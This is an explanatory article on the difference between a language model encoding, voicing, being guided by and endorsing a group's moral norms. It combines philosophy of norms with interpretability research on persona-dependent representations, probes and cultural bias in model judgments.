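# Representing a group's norms versus endorsing them in language models

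## What is the difference between knowing a group's norm and holding it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The writing comes from people who disagree about right and wrong, so to predict it well, a model has to learn what many different groups approve of and condemn. Learning these standards does not mean that the model acts on them. People, too, often know a norm without holding it. For example, a historian of duelling who has never challenged anyone can say exactly when a gentleman had to issue a challenge. Philosophers of law and ethics have described several ways of knowing a rule without living by it, and most of their distinctions also apply to language models.

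Suppose a man refuses to lend his sister money, although he has it. Members of internet forum A think adults owe their relatives nothing, and they tell him he did nothing wrong. Members of forum B think family comes first, and they call him selfish. A model trained on both forums can predict both verdicts. It will continue a thread from A with something like "it's your money" and a thread from B with something like "she's your sister". If writing a verdict were enough for holding the view behind it, the model would hold both views at once. Something more must be true of the model before it makes sense to say that it holds either.

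### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer collects a vast corpus of web pages, books, forum threads and computer code, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The corpus contains the actual next token, so the developer can score the prediction. The usual score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

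The network's loss doesn't depend on whether a text is true or an opinion is decent. When a thread on forum B continues with "selfish", the network lowers its loss by making that word more likely on forum B and less likely on forum A.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which does little except continue text. If someone types in a question, the model may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. The continuation depends on the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces the next token. A forum's name, the tone of earlier replies and even the spelling change what is likely to follow. To generate longer text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A base model can therefore produce the text of many personas, which are speakers or characters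 with traits and values, such as the indignant aunt on forum B or the man on forum A who thinks every family loan ends badly.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer keeps adjusting the model's parameters, now using example dialogues, judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two answers is better, and rewards for completing tasks. This training makes one persona, the Assistant, the default in conversations with users, but the model can still produce the others. A user who asks the finished assistant to write as a regular of forum B will usually get a convincing imitation.

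### What a norm is

A norm is a standard that a group applies to conduct: what its members expect of one another and criticise people for breaching. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an exact account of one large class of them, social norms. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, considers a rule of behaviour R for situations of type S, in which people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in a population P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

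- Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
- Each prefers to conform to R in those situations, provided she believes that enough others conform and that enough others expect her to. For some people the second belief has to include the possibility of punishment or reward.

In the loan example, let R be the rule "lend to a relative who asks and is in need", and let P be the members of forum B. A typical member knows the rule, thinks the others follow it and expect him to follow it, and, given those beliefs, prefers to follow it. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, call the belief about what people will do first-order and the belief about what people think ought to be done second-order. Because the definition is relative to a population, R can be a norm on forum B but not on forum A, and someone can know both facts without contradiction.

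The preference is conditional, which makes norm-following hard to identify from behavior. Bicchieri shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. For example, a brother and sister might each choose whether to help the other. A kind brother and a norm-following brother both like mutual help best and mutual refusal second best. But the kind brother would rather help and get nothing back than take help and give none, while the norm-follower may prefer the reverse. As long as both siblings help, an onlooker cannot tell which kind of brother he is watching without finding out what the brother would do if his sister stopped helping.

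A norm can also influence people who are rarely seen complying with it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who tried hard to avoid owing favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and be owed something in return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer would seldom have seen them comply with a norm of reciprocity, but they did not break it, and it explains much of what they did. Similarly, a brother who lets the phone ring when his sister calls may know forum B's rule as well as anyone on the forum.

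On this account, a norm is a fact about what the people in a group believe and prefer. Both members and people hostile to the group can learn that fact.

### Accepting a rule and stating it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that earlier theorists, who treated legal rules as threats backed by punishment, had left out the internal point of view (*The Concept of Law*, 1961). *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro, 2006) explains this as the practical attitude of accepting a rule. A group's members may have this attitude toward its norms, which an enemy lacks. Insiders can also lack it, as Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" does. He lives under the law but cares only about escaping the penalty, so his point of view is external.

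Shapiro distinguishes four positions, each of which someone could take toward forum B. A statistician could count how many members refuse loans and how often they are scolded for it, without asking what anybody thinks. An ethnographer could describe the forum as its members see it and report that they regard a refusal as a betrayal. *H. L. A. Hart*, an account of Hart's legal philosophy, calls this the moderate external point of view and treats it as the characteristic stance of a legal theorist. A third person could lend to his sister only because the others would otherwise hound him off the forum. A fourth could lend because he accepts the rule, and only he takes the internal point of view.

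Acceptance, as Shapiro reconstructs it from Hart, is a commitment to behave in certain ways. The person intends to conform, uses words like "ought" and "wrong" to criticise those who do not, and does not object when others make such criticisms. Acceptance does not require moral approval. Hart allowed that people accept rules out of self-interest, from tradition or from a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law simply to collect a salary. Hart also denied that acceptance is a feeling of compulsion, so one can ask whether a language model treats forum B's rule as a standard without first settling whether it feels anything. But people disagree about whether a model intends anything, so it is safer to ask whether its choices depend on the rule.

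Hart matched the two points of view with two kinds of statement. An internal statement, such as "He ought to have lent her the money," normally expresses acceptance of the rule. An external statement, such as "On forum B they expect people to lend to family," reports that a group has a rule, which the speaker may or may not share. A model that continues a thread from forum B produces many internal statements, but their form isn't evidence that the model accepts the rule, because pretraining rewards the network for matching whatever form the members used.

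People also use the internal form without acceptance, making what Joseph Raz calls detached statements. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses two of Raz's cases. In one, an Orthodox Jew who is hazy about Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the answer is not the friend's own view of what the man ought to do. In the other, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian, "You should not eat this dish," though he sees no reason to avoid it himself. The same sentence from a fellow vegetarian would be a committed statement. Similarly, a regular of forum A who thinks the brother owes nothing can give a newcomer to forum B sound advice about that forum's rules by saying "you should lend her the money."

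McBride takes a detached sentence, one the speaker does not believe outright, to mean "you ought: if you intend to follow forum B's rules, to lend". The man can satisfy this either by lending or by giving up on forum B. McBride puts the "ought" first because he rejects the more obvious reading, "if you intend to follow forum B's rules, you ought to lend". On that reading, anyone who had the intention could infer that he ought to lend, full stop, and McBride does not think that intending something can create a duty in this way. He tests his version on "you ought: if you intend to be a serial killer, to murder several people". This is harmless, because a separate and stronger norm against murder requires the person to comply by dropping the intention.

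R. M. Hare's theory of moral language leaves less room for detachment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he distinguished a moral word's descriptive meaning, the facts that make its use correct, from its prescriptive meaning, which is tied to commands. In his view, "He ought to lend" entails "let him lend". Anyone who sincerely assents to the first has an overriding desire that the man lend, and anyone who sincerely assents to "I ought to lend" intends to lend if he can. The standard objection is that people often fail to do what they admit they ought to do. Hare replied that such people may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" without its full prescriptive force.

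Hare called one such use "inverted commas". The speaker borrows a moral word to allude to what other people call right or good, as in "he did the 'decent' thing and paid up". Someone from forum A can say that the brother "ought" to have lent and mean only that forum B calls this obligatory. Where a group agrees on its standards, "a good brother" also describes what the brother does, and on forum B a good brother lends. A text predictor can learn this descriptive part of a moral word from examples of which brothers each forum calls good. Whether it could get from there to a prescription of its own is a further question, since Hare, like Hume, held that no "ought" follows from an "is".

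Hare and Raz disagree about whether a speaker can make a moral judgement without being committed to it. *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* attributes to Hare the test that an "ought" is moral only if the speaker's own adherence necessarily goes with it. Raz answered that people make detached moral judgements as well as detached legal ones, but the paper argues that his answer fails. This dispute is about what the sentences mean, and both sides can agree that a speaker may correctly apply a rule in plain "ought" language without holding it. When a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian that they ought not to eat a dish, the other guests know the speaker eats meat, so they don't infer that the speaker is vegetarian. People who read a model's output have no such knowledge of the speaker.

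### Being in the grip of a norm

Hart, Raz and Hare all show that a person can state a norm without holding it. Allan Gibbard drew attention to norms that govern people who do not avow them. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* he distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. According to Jonathan Birch's abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Gibbard thought that acceptance depends on language and is uniquely human, while being in the grip of a norm is non-linguistic and shared with animals such as dogs. Birch thinks that being in the grip of a norm covers a wide range, from bare motivational tendencies to much more sophisticated mechanisms that guide action unconsciously.

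The brother might be such a case, since he accepts forum A's norm but is in the grip of B's. He argues on forum A, with conviction, that adults owe their relatives nothing, yet when his sister calls, he opens his banking app before he realizes it.

Obedience experiments show the same split with more at stake. Milgram (1963) had an experimenter order unsuspecting subjects to give a victim electric shocks, using a simulated shock generator. About two thirds of people ordered to act against their conscience in this way obeyed, according to Santa Clara University's *Conscience and Authority*. One reading is that these subjects accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of a norm of obeying the person in charge. The same article describes a later study by the psychologist Steven Sherman. His colleague telephoned people, asked what they would do if ordered to carry out a certain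 objectionable act, and discussed it with them. When they received the order some weeks later, two thirds refused. The studies differ in more than the telephone call, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people who have put a norm into words can sometimes follow it despite being in the grip of another.

Language models can state norms, but the usual doubt is whether their behavior reflects those norms at all.

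### A scale with four steps

These distinctions can be ordered from encoding a norm to endorsing it. A model encodes a norm if it contains information about what some group regards as right, whether or not that information affects what the model does. It voices a norm if it produces text that states or applies it, which an imitator or a reporter can also do. A norm guides a model's actions if the model's own choices depend on it across situations, including those where no group is named or imitated. A model endorses a norm if it is guided by it and also treats it as a standard for criticising and correcting its own conduct and that of others.

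| Step | Human case | A model and the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | An anthropologist who has learned the rule and keeps it to herself | Carries information that separates B's verdict from A's |
| Voicing | An actor speaking his lines | Writes "she's your sister" in a thread from forum B |
| Being guided | A man who conforms from habit | Handles the man's mail and drafts a yes to his sister, though nobody has mentioned a forum |
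| Endorsing | A committed member of the group | Also objects to a draft that refuses her, its own included, and corrects it on that ground |

Someone can predict a group's verdicts without voicing them, and can voice them without holding the norm behind them. After years of fieldwork, an anthropologist can predict every verdict a village will reach on loans between siblings without ever voicing one herself. An actor who plays the aunt from forum B can denounce the brother on stage and then refuse his own sister a loan. He states the norm in his lines but doesn't use it in his own decisions.

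The habitual conformer is the hardest of the four to identify. He has always lent to family when asked, whether or not anyone is watching, and he never reproaches people who do not. Hart noticed that people do not treat their habits as standards. As Shapiro illustrates, hardly anyone thinks "I should have said 'um' more often today". But Bicchieri points out that people often follow norms automatically, in response to cues in the situation, and become aware of the beliefs and preferences behind their conduct only when something upsets them. A man who lends without thinking may find that he is outraged when his brother refuses to lend, in which case he was never merely conforming out of habit. His case shows guidance without endorsement only if the refusal leaves him indifferent.

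Holmes's bad man also belongs at this third step, but only barely. He may count as following a social norm on Bicchieri's definition, which allows the prospect of punishment to be the motive, but he does not accept the rule on Hart's. His conduct depends on the norm as long as someone might catch him. Being guided is a matter of degree, and the case that a norm guides someone's choices is stronger when they follow it across a wider range of situations. The committed member lends even when nobody would know, and when he fails to lend, he thinks his sister has a right to complain.

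A higher step on the scale does not always include all the lower ones. People keep rules that they could not state. Bicchieri mentions the rule against staring at passers-by, which newcomers to a country learn by trial and error because no code contains it. Gibbard's dogs follow norms without stating anything. Similarly, a model that fails to voice a norm may still be influenced by it. Sincerely avowing a norm is also not enough to reach the top step. The brother who argues for forum A's view but cannot stop lending treats A's norm as a standard, but he does not endorse it because it does not guide him. An occasional lapse would not rule out endorsement, and Bicchieri's definition also allows for lapses.

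### What "the model itself" means

If a user asks what forum B would say about the brother, the answer is about forum B, and if the user asks for a scene in which an aunt tells him off, the verdict is the aunt's. "The model itself" means the deployed system in its default role, with no group named and no character to play. For example, the user has described the loan and asked for advice, or has handed over an inbox with the sister's request in it. If the system's choices in cases like these depend on a norm, that norm is a candidate for one of the model's own. Whether it belongs to the network or only to the Assistant is a further question.

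A model's actions mostly take the form of text, so voicing a norm and acting on it can look alike. "Families should help each other" states a norm. Sending a letter on the man's behalf that promises his sister the money is conduct, and so is approving a bank transfer or refusing to carry one out. Advice lies in between. When the Assistant tells the man he should lend, without any forum prompting it, it voices a norm and may also be acting on one. To find out, one would need more than a single reply. One would have to vary the sum, the relative and the wording of the request, and check whether the advice still followed the rule, and then whether the letters and transfers did too.

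## How can one network encode norms that contradict each other?

A model can encode conflicting norms without contradicting itself if it ties each verdict to the people who hold it. "Forum A approves of the refusal" and "forum B condemns the refusal" are both true of the brother who kept his money, even though "he was wrong to refuse" and "he was not wrong to refuse" cannot both be. Similarly, a travel guide can list keeping left as the rule in Britain and keeping right as the rule in France. The model would contradict itself only if it left out who holds each verdict and presented both as its own.

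A network trained on both forums can give different predictions for a thread headed "forum A" and a thread headed "forum B", so the training doesn't require incompatible outputs. The case is harder when the context doesn't show which forum the thread comes from, such as when it contains only the story of the loan. The network must then produce a single set of probabilities, although its training text contains continuations from both forums.

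### Averaging over groups

The best prediction in that case is a weighted average of what each group would say:

P(verdict | context) = sum over groups of P(group | context) × P(verdict | group, context)

The vertical bar means "given". P(group | context) is the chance that the text comes from a particular group, given the context so far. P(verdict | group, context) is the chance that someone from that group would give the verdict in that context. Suppose 60% of threads like this one come from forum A and 40% from forum B. If 90% of replies on A and 20% of replies on B approve of the refusal, the chance of an approving reply is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

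Now suppose the post also contains a greeting that is six times as common on forum B as on forum A. The greeting changes the odds of A to B from 3:2 to 3:12, so the probabilities become 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If the greeting doesn't otherwise affect the reply, the chance of approval falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The model's estimate of which forum the post comes from has changed, but the forums' norms and the model's information about them have not.

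When the program picks words according to these probabilities, about 62 threads in 100 open with an approving reply and the other 38 with a condemning one, so the figure of 0.62 doesn't represent a lukewarm opinion that someone holds. The first reply then becomes part of the context for predicting the next. After an approving reply, the chance that the thread comes from forum A rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.62, or 0.87, and the chance that the next reply also approves rises to about 0.81, assuming that members of a forum don't influence each other. The preceding text is therefore enough to explain why an ideal predictor tends to keep expressing a norm once it has started.

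Pretraining pushes a network toward this average. If 62% of replies in the corpus approve, a network that gives approval a probability of 0.62 has an average loss of about 0.66 on that choice. A network that predicted as if every thread came from forum A would give approval a probability of 0.9. Its average loss would be about 0.94, because its loss on each condemning reply would be 2.3.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a more general form of the formula. It covers every possible speaker in every possible state of belief, emotion and purpose, rather than two groups, so the sum becomes an integral. They argue that a base model would match this mixture in an idealised limit, with enough representative text and training run to convergence. They tested one consequence on five collections of dialogues, using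 seven base models and the post-trained version of each. If a model's probabilities match those of human writers, human replies should be about as predictable to the model as replies it generates itself. This was roughly true of the base models, but the post-trained models gave much higher probabilities to their own replies than to human ones. Kang and colleagues think this happens because post-training fixes a single voice, so the context no longer selects the speaker's personality. Their test covered conversation in general rather than moral verdicts, but it suggests that the weighted average describes base models better than it describes assistants.

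Even for a base model, the formula describes what an ideal predictor would output, not how a network computes it. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any predictor that gets the frequencies right. A network might reach 0.62 and 0.34 through thousands of small associations between phrases, without representing the probability that the thread comes from forum A. Researchers have to look at the network's activations to find out whether it represents that probability.

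### A direction for who is speaking

A network processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is defined by a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives how far the point lies along that direction. A linear probe learns the weights from labelled examples.

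Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for the political viewpoint that a model is imitating. They asked three small chat models for a statement by each of 552 US lawmakers and recorded the activations just before the statement began. They then fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B, one of the three models, has 1,024 heads. Each probe predicted a score that political scientists compute from a lawmaker's votes, from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

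The probes learned from half the lawmakers and ranked the other half. The best single head in each model reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15, and more flexible, non-linear probes did hardly better than the linear ones. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a probe could achieve most of the 0.85 by identifying each lawmaker's party. With two parties of equal size whose scores do not overlap, a probe that separated the parties but ordered the members of each at random would reach 0.75.

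The models might also have memorised the scores, which are public. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without further training, to prompts asking for reports from 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with politically balanced panels' ratings of the outlets' slant, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Memorised facts about members of Congress would not have produced that result, so the probes had detected something that lawmakers and news outlets share.

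Kim and colleagues also steered the models by adding multiples of the probes' directions to the activations while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and gun control. Pushing towards the conservative end made the text more conservative. The correlation between the push and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. The push worked in the early and middle layers but had almost no effect in the later ones, as one would expect if the middle layers compute whose viewpoint the text expresses and the later layers use the result to choose words.

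The models in that experiment received a name, but Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, gave Llama 3.1 8B only the words of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its activations ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many of the tweets had no political content, but Tam concludes that the model encodes more about the author's party than its answers show. The model may therefore already carry information about which group a text comes from before it generates anything in a group's name.

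These findings suggest one way a network could encode contradictory norms. It could represent concepts such as loans, sisters, duty and selfishness the same way whoever is speaking, and add a marker for whose viewpoint the text expresses. Later layers would then combine the marker with the concepts to produce a verdict. Switching from forum A to forum B would change the marker but not the representations of the concepts.

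Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, offer some support for a compact marker of this kind. They had two Llama models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. A single direction separated the two sets of characters, and the default assistant lay near the honest ones. Deception probes trained on only three such persona directions usually transferred better to unfamiliar datasets than probes trained on all the activations. But some probes did worse on the dataset they had been trained on, and both models were small, the larger having only 8 billion parameters.

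The marker probably involves more than one direction. In Tam's experiment, the direction from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one scored only 0.715, far below the trained probe. Removing the trained probe's direction made some of the model's text neutral, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning that it would be "a step back for patient care". Kim and colleagues also caution that a single left–right line may suit American politics better than the politics of less polarised countries.

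### A map that changes with the persona

In the other picture, concepts change position when the network takes on a persona, so there is no fixed map. "Refusing a relative" would lie near "selfish" when the network is producing text from forum B and near "reasonable" when it is producing text from forum A. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) tested this idea with political personas in Llama 3.1 8B.

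They used four system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. They left one empty and used the others to instruct the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant, an American liberal Democrat, or an American conservative Republican. Under each prompt, they recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words, averaging over five short requests, such as one for the word's meaning. They then built 33 axes, including "good–bad" and "liberal–conservative", separately for each prompt. To make an axis, they took ten pairs of opposed words, subtracted the activations for one word in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences. A word's position on an axis is the cosine of the angle between its activations and that axis.

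With no system prompt, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (r = .02). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak association (r = .21). Changing the one-sentence persona instruction reversed which political side went with "good". Words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = .75), as did words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = .79).

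The largest change was in approval of one's own party, but concepts that matter to how each side judges conduct also changed. "Collective" pointed partly in the same direction as "good" under the liberal persona (a cosine of .29) and was almost unrelated to it under the conservative persona. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", had a cosine of .29 with "good" under the conservative persona and .02 under the liberal one.

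Kozlowski and colleagues found similar changes in seven other post-trained models, from four families in all and with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the angles between axes under the conservative persona from those under the liberal persona. These differences correlated at .84 on average between models. To compare them with differences between real partisan texts, Kozlowski and colleagues trained an older kind of language model, which gives every word one fixed position, on about 69 million tokens of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and another on the same amount of conservative material. The liberal–conservative differences between these two models correlated at .64 on average with the differences between personas.

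The persona instruction must affect different words differently, because the angles between the axes changed. The simplest marker would add the same list of numbers, v, to the activations for every word. Subtracting "bad" from "good" would then give (good + v) − (bad + v) = good − bad, so the axes and the angles between them would stay the same.

A marker could still start the process. Earlier layers might encode who is speaking, and later layers might use this to recompute the position of each word. The depths of the effects fit this sequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Tam's probe for party was already accurate by layer 14, while the opposed political maps appeared at roughly half the model's depth and grew stronger after that. This evidence is only suggestive, because Tam gave the model tweets and Kozlowski and colleagues gave it instructions.

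Most of the map also stayed the same. "Lawyer" remained close to "attorney" under both political personas, and the "kind–cruel" axis remained close to "good–bad". When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole request, the differences between personas were about half as large as when they used only the final token, from which the model begins its answer. Some of the rearrangement may therefore reflect preparation for a particular reply.

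Their steering experiment supports a link between the map and the model's answers. They pushed the activations along one axis, such as "soft–hard", while the model rated words on another, such as "good–bad". The angles between axes under a persona predicted the resulting changes in ratings, with a correlation of .59 for the liberal persona and .74 for the conservative one. Angles from the opposite persona predicted them less well, at .44 and .57. But angles from the helpful-assistant prompt predicted them nearly as well as the persona's own, at .54 and .64, which again suggests that the personas share much of the map.

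Representations can also change during a conversation, without any instruction to adopt a persona. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, then replayed a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start, the model's activations placed "no" on the factual side for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (felt experiences). By the end, they placed "yes" there. Answers to basic science questions moved little.

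In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against. The readings swung back and forth as the model switched sides. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect than a conversation in which the model itself seemed to have claimed to be conscious. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the representations change with the role the model is playing and do not show a lasting change in its knowledge or "beliefs". The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

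Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less internal change in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They then tested false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. They scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. When they trained the model on 300 answers in a character's voice, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the probe's scale. They also report little internal change from prompting. The persona did have some effect, because false claims that the character would have accepted held up better than those the character would have rejected.

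Subject matter may explain the disagreement better than where the probed text appeared in the conversation. The existence of an aether is a settled question, and results on settled questions were fairly stable in all three studies. In the work on political personas, many conservative factual claims still registered as untrue under the conservative persona, and the model rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues examined answers in the model's own turn. But when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn, they found no significant difference.

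The evidence therefore favours a mixture of the two pictures, in which most representations are shared across personas but those of contested norms change with the persona. Representations of established facts are less likely to change. Nearly every speaker in a corpus treats the boiling point of water the same way, so one fixed representation works for all of them, but no single representation of "refusing a relative" would predict what both forums say.

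### What a probe for "right" measures

If a researcher trains a probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions and applies it to the brother's refusal, the result may not reflect the model's own moral view. The training examples usually have obvious answers. Most people would condemn lying to a supervisor about being sick, for example, and so would the Assistant and nearly any character the model might play. The probe can learn to track any of these verdicts and still get every example right. The verdicts differ only when the question is contested and the speaker changes.

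| What the probe might track | Reading on the refusal when the model voices forum A | Reading when it voices forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Most people's verdict | The same in both cases | The same in both cases |
| A view the model keeps in every role | The same in both cases | The same in both cases |
| The current speaker's verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on thousands of uncontroversial actions, with no persona. The probes classified about 99% of new uncontroversial actions correctly, and their accuracy on such actions stayed high under political personas. When the same probes were applied, unchanged, to contested actions concerning abortion, gun ownership, labor unions and other topics, their output matched the speaker's verdict. For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across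 the three kinds of probe from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative persona.

Truth probes showed a similar but less regular pattern. Under the conservative persona, they put the probability that claims liberals usually endorse were true well below 50%. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the eight models, the estimates from one kind of truth probe moved in the unexpected direction on conservative claims.

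Removing the persona does not solve the problem, because the Assistant is a speaker too. With no system prompt, the morality probes classified nearly all the liberal stances as acceptable, but Llama 3.1 8B also tends to endorse liberal positions when asked. The probes might therefore be detecting a norm that guides the model, or only the answer the Assistant is about to give. Even if the network really does adopt a conservative's view while playing one, a view that lasts only as long as the instruction would not be the model's own norm.

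Kim and colleagues had a model write an essay on immigration and applied the political probe to each token. The readings were liberal where the essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems. The model probably hadn't changed its politics between paragraphs, since the essay was only presenting each side's case in turn.

Lampinen and colleagues produced a more extreme case by telling Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showing it a couple of reversed answers. This reversed the readings of an ethics probe that they had trained on yes/no questions with no other context. They suspect that such a probe tracks the answer the situation calls for, which is normally the ethical answer because post-training rewards ethical answers. For factual questions, they tried to fix this problem by adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. The improved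 probe still reversed on the relevant questions during the conversation about consciousness, so training on one kind of role-play had not made it reliable in another.

A direction that gave the same reading in every role would be a better candidate for the model's own view, but it could equally represent what most people think. To tell which, researchers also have to test whether the model's choices depend on the direction, for example by steering.

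### When one group's norms affect another's

In a perfect mixture, changing forum A's verdicts would not affect P(verdict | forum B, context). But a real network uses the same parameters to predict every group, so a norm that is common in its training text may distort its predictions about people who do not share it.

In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) looked for this effect in six base models and their post-trained versions. They first found a direction that separated right from wrong, using thousands of everyday scenarios that people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain had judged. They then gave the models 1,818 short stories about manners in 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour in each was acceptable. In one story, a guest in Lebanon correctly presents her flowers with both hands.

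In most of the models, errors correlated with how the norms aligned with the direction for right and wrong. The post-trained version of Llama 2 13B leaned more toward rejecting acceptable customs the less they aligned with "right" (r = −.55), and more toward approving unacceptable acts the more they aligned with it (r = .59). In the base version, the correlations were only −.30 and .32. The pattern was also stronger after post-training in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but not in Llama 2 7B, and it was weak or inconsistent in the two Gemma 2 models. Among the acceptable customs, those from North America, Europe and Central Asia aligned best with the direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa aligned worst.

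Not all of these errors are failures of separation, because the stories leave the country implicit and a model may not be able to tell whose manners are in question. If most of its training text comes from English-speaking countries, even an ideal predictor would then lean toward those countries' verdict, because P(group | context) favours them. A second test avoids this problem by naming the culture. When asked whether people in Poland smile a lot when they meet, a model chose the answer that they smile warmly and keep eye contact. The correct answer was that they nod politely without prolonged eye contact. Across 1,227 questions of this kind, the wrong answers that post-trained Llama 2 13B chose lay closer to "right" than the correct answers it missed. The base version showed no such difference. In this test, the model gave an answer closer to Anglo-American ideas of good conduct even though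 the question named the group.

Ramezani and Xu also pushed the activations for the customs along this direction, toward "right", in the middle layers. Llama 2 13B then rejected fewer acceptable customs, and its overall score improved. But it also became more likely to approve unacceptable behaviour, so part of the gain may come from a greater tendency to approve behaviour in general. The experiment shows that the direction affects the model's judgments of other cultures' manners, but not that it is the main source of the mistakes.

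Scarce data could produce the same mistakes. If the corpus contained only a few threads from forum B, a network would have little evidence of what the forum's members think about loans and would fall back on what people elsewhere say. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge this possibility and suggest comparing norms that appear often in the training text with norms that appear rarely. If a model also misjudges well-documented customs whenever they point away from "right", a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the mistakes.

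## What decides which group's norms a model voices?

The context decides which group's norms a model voices, because any feature that is more common in one group's writing than in another's can give the first group's verdicts more weight in the model's prediction. A user can cause this shift on purpose by typing "answer as a regular of forum B", or by accident by asking about the loan in Spanish, after a long exchange of jokes, or in the middle of a Python file. An ideal predictor would respond to these accidental cues only as far as they carried information about the speaker. Real models also respond to some cues that carry almost none, and when users name a group outright, the models' answers often fit that group badly.

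### Naming the group

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested how well models respond to the names of 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate each society's average ratings in a survey of 25,422 people, who rated how appropriate behaviours were from −2.5 to 2.5. The survey covered 150 scenarios, with 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in 10 situations each.

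Changing the society's name changed the estimates, but they varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the estimates with the ratings across societies, and the average correlation was between .23 and .33, depending on the model. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. They generally did best on behaviours that people object to as vulgar, perhaps because people write more explicitly about these cultural differences.

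A predictor that knows little about a society should keep its estimates close to the average, so the low variation need not reflect a pull back to a default view. If the estimates correlate with the true values at .3, squared error is smallest when they vary about 30% as much as the true values. The models' estimates varied more than 40% as much. The comparison is rough because both figures are averages over many scenarios, but it suggests that the models drew larger contrasts between societies than their information supported, even though those contrasts were smaller than the real ones.

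The models still understated the differences when Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, or used a scale from 0 to 100, so the wording of the question doesn't explain the result. The survey sample is also an unlikely explanation. About 70% of the respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 about students instead of people in general raised its average correlation with the students' ratings only from .28 to .30. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern for broad cultural values: the models' profiles of all countries were close together near the middle of the scale.

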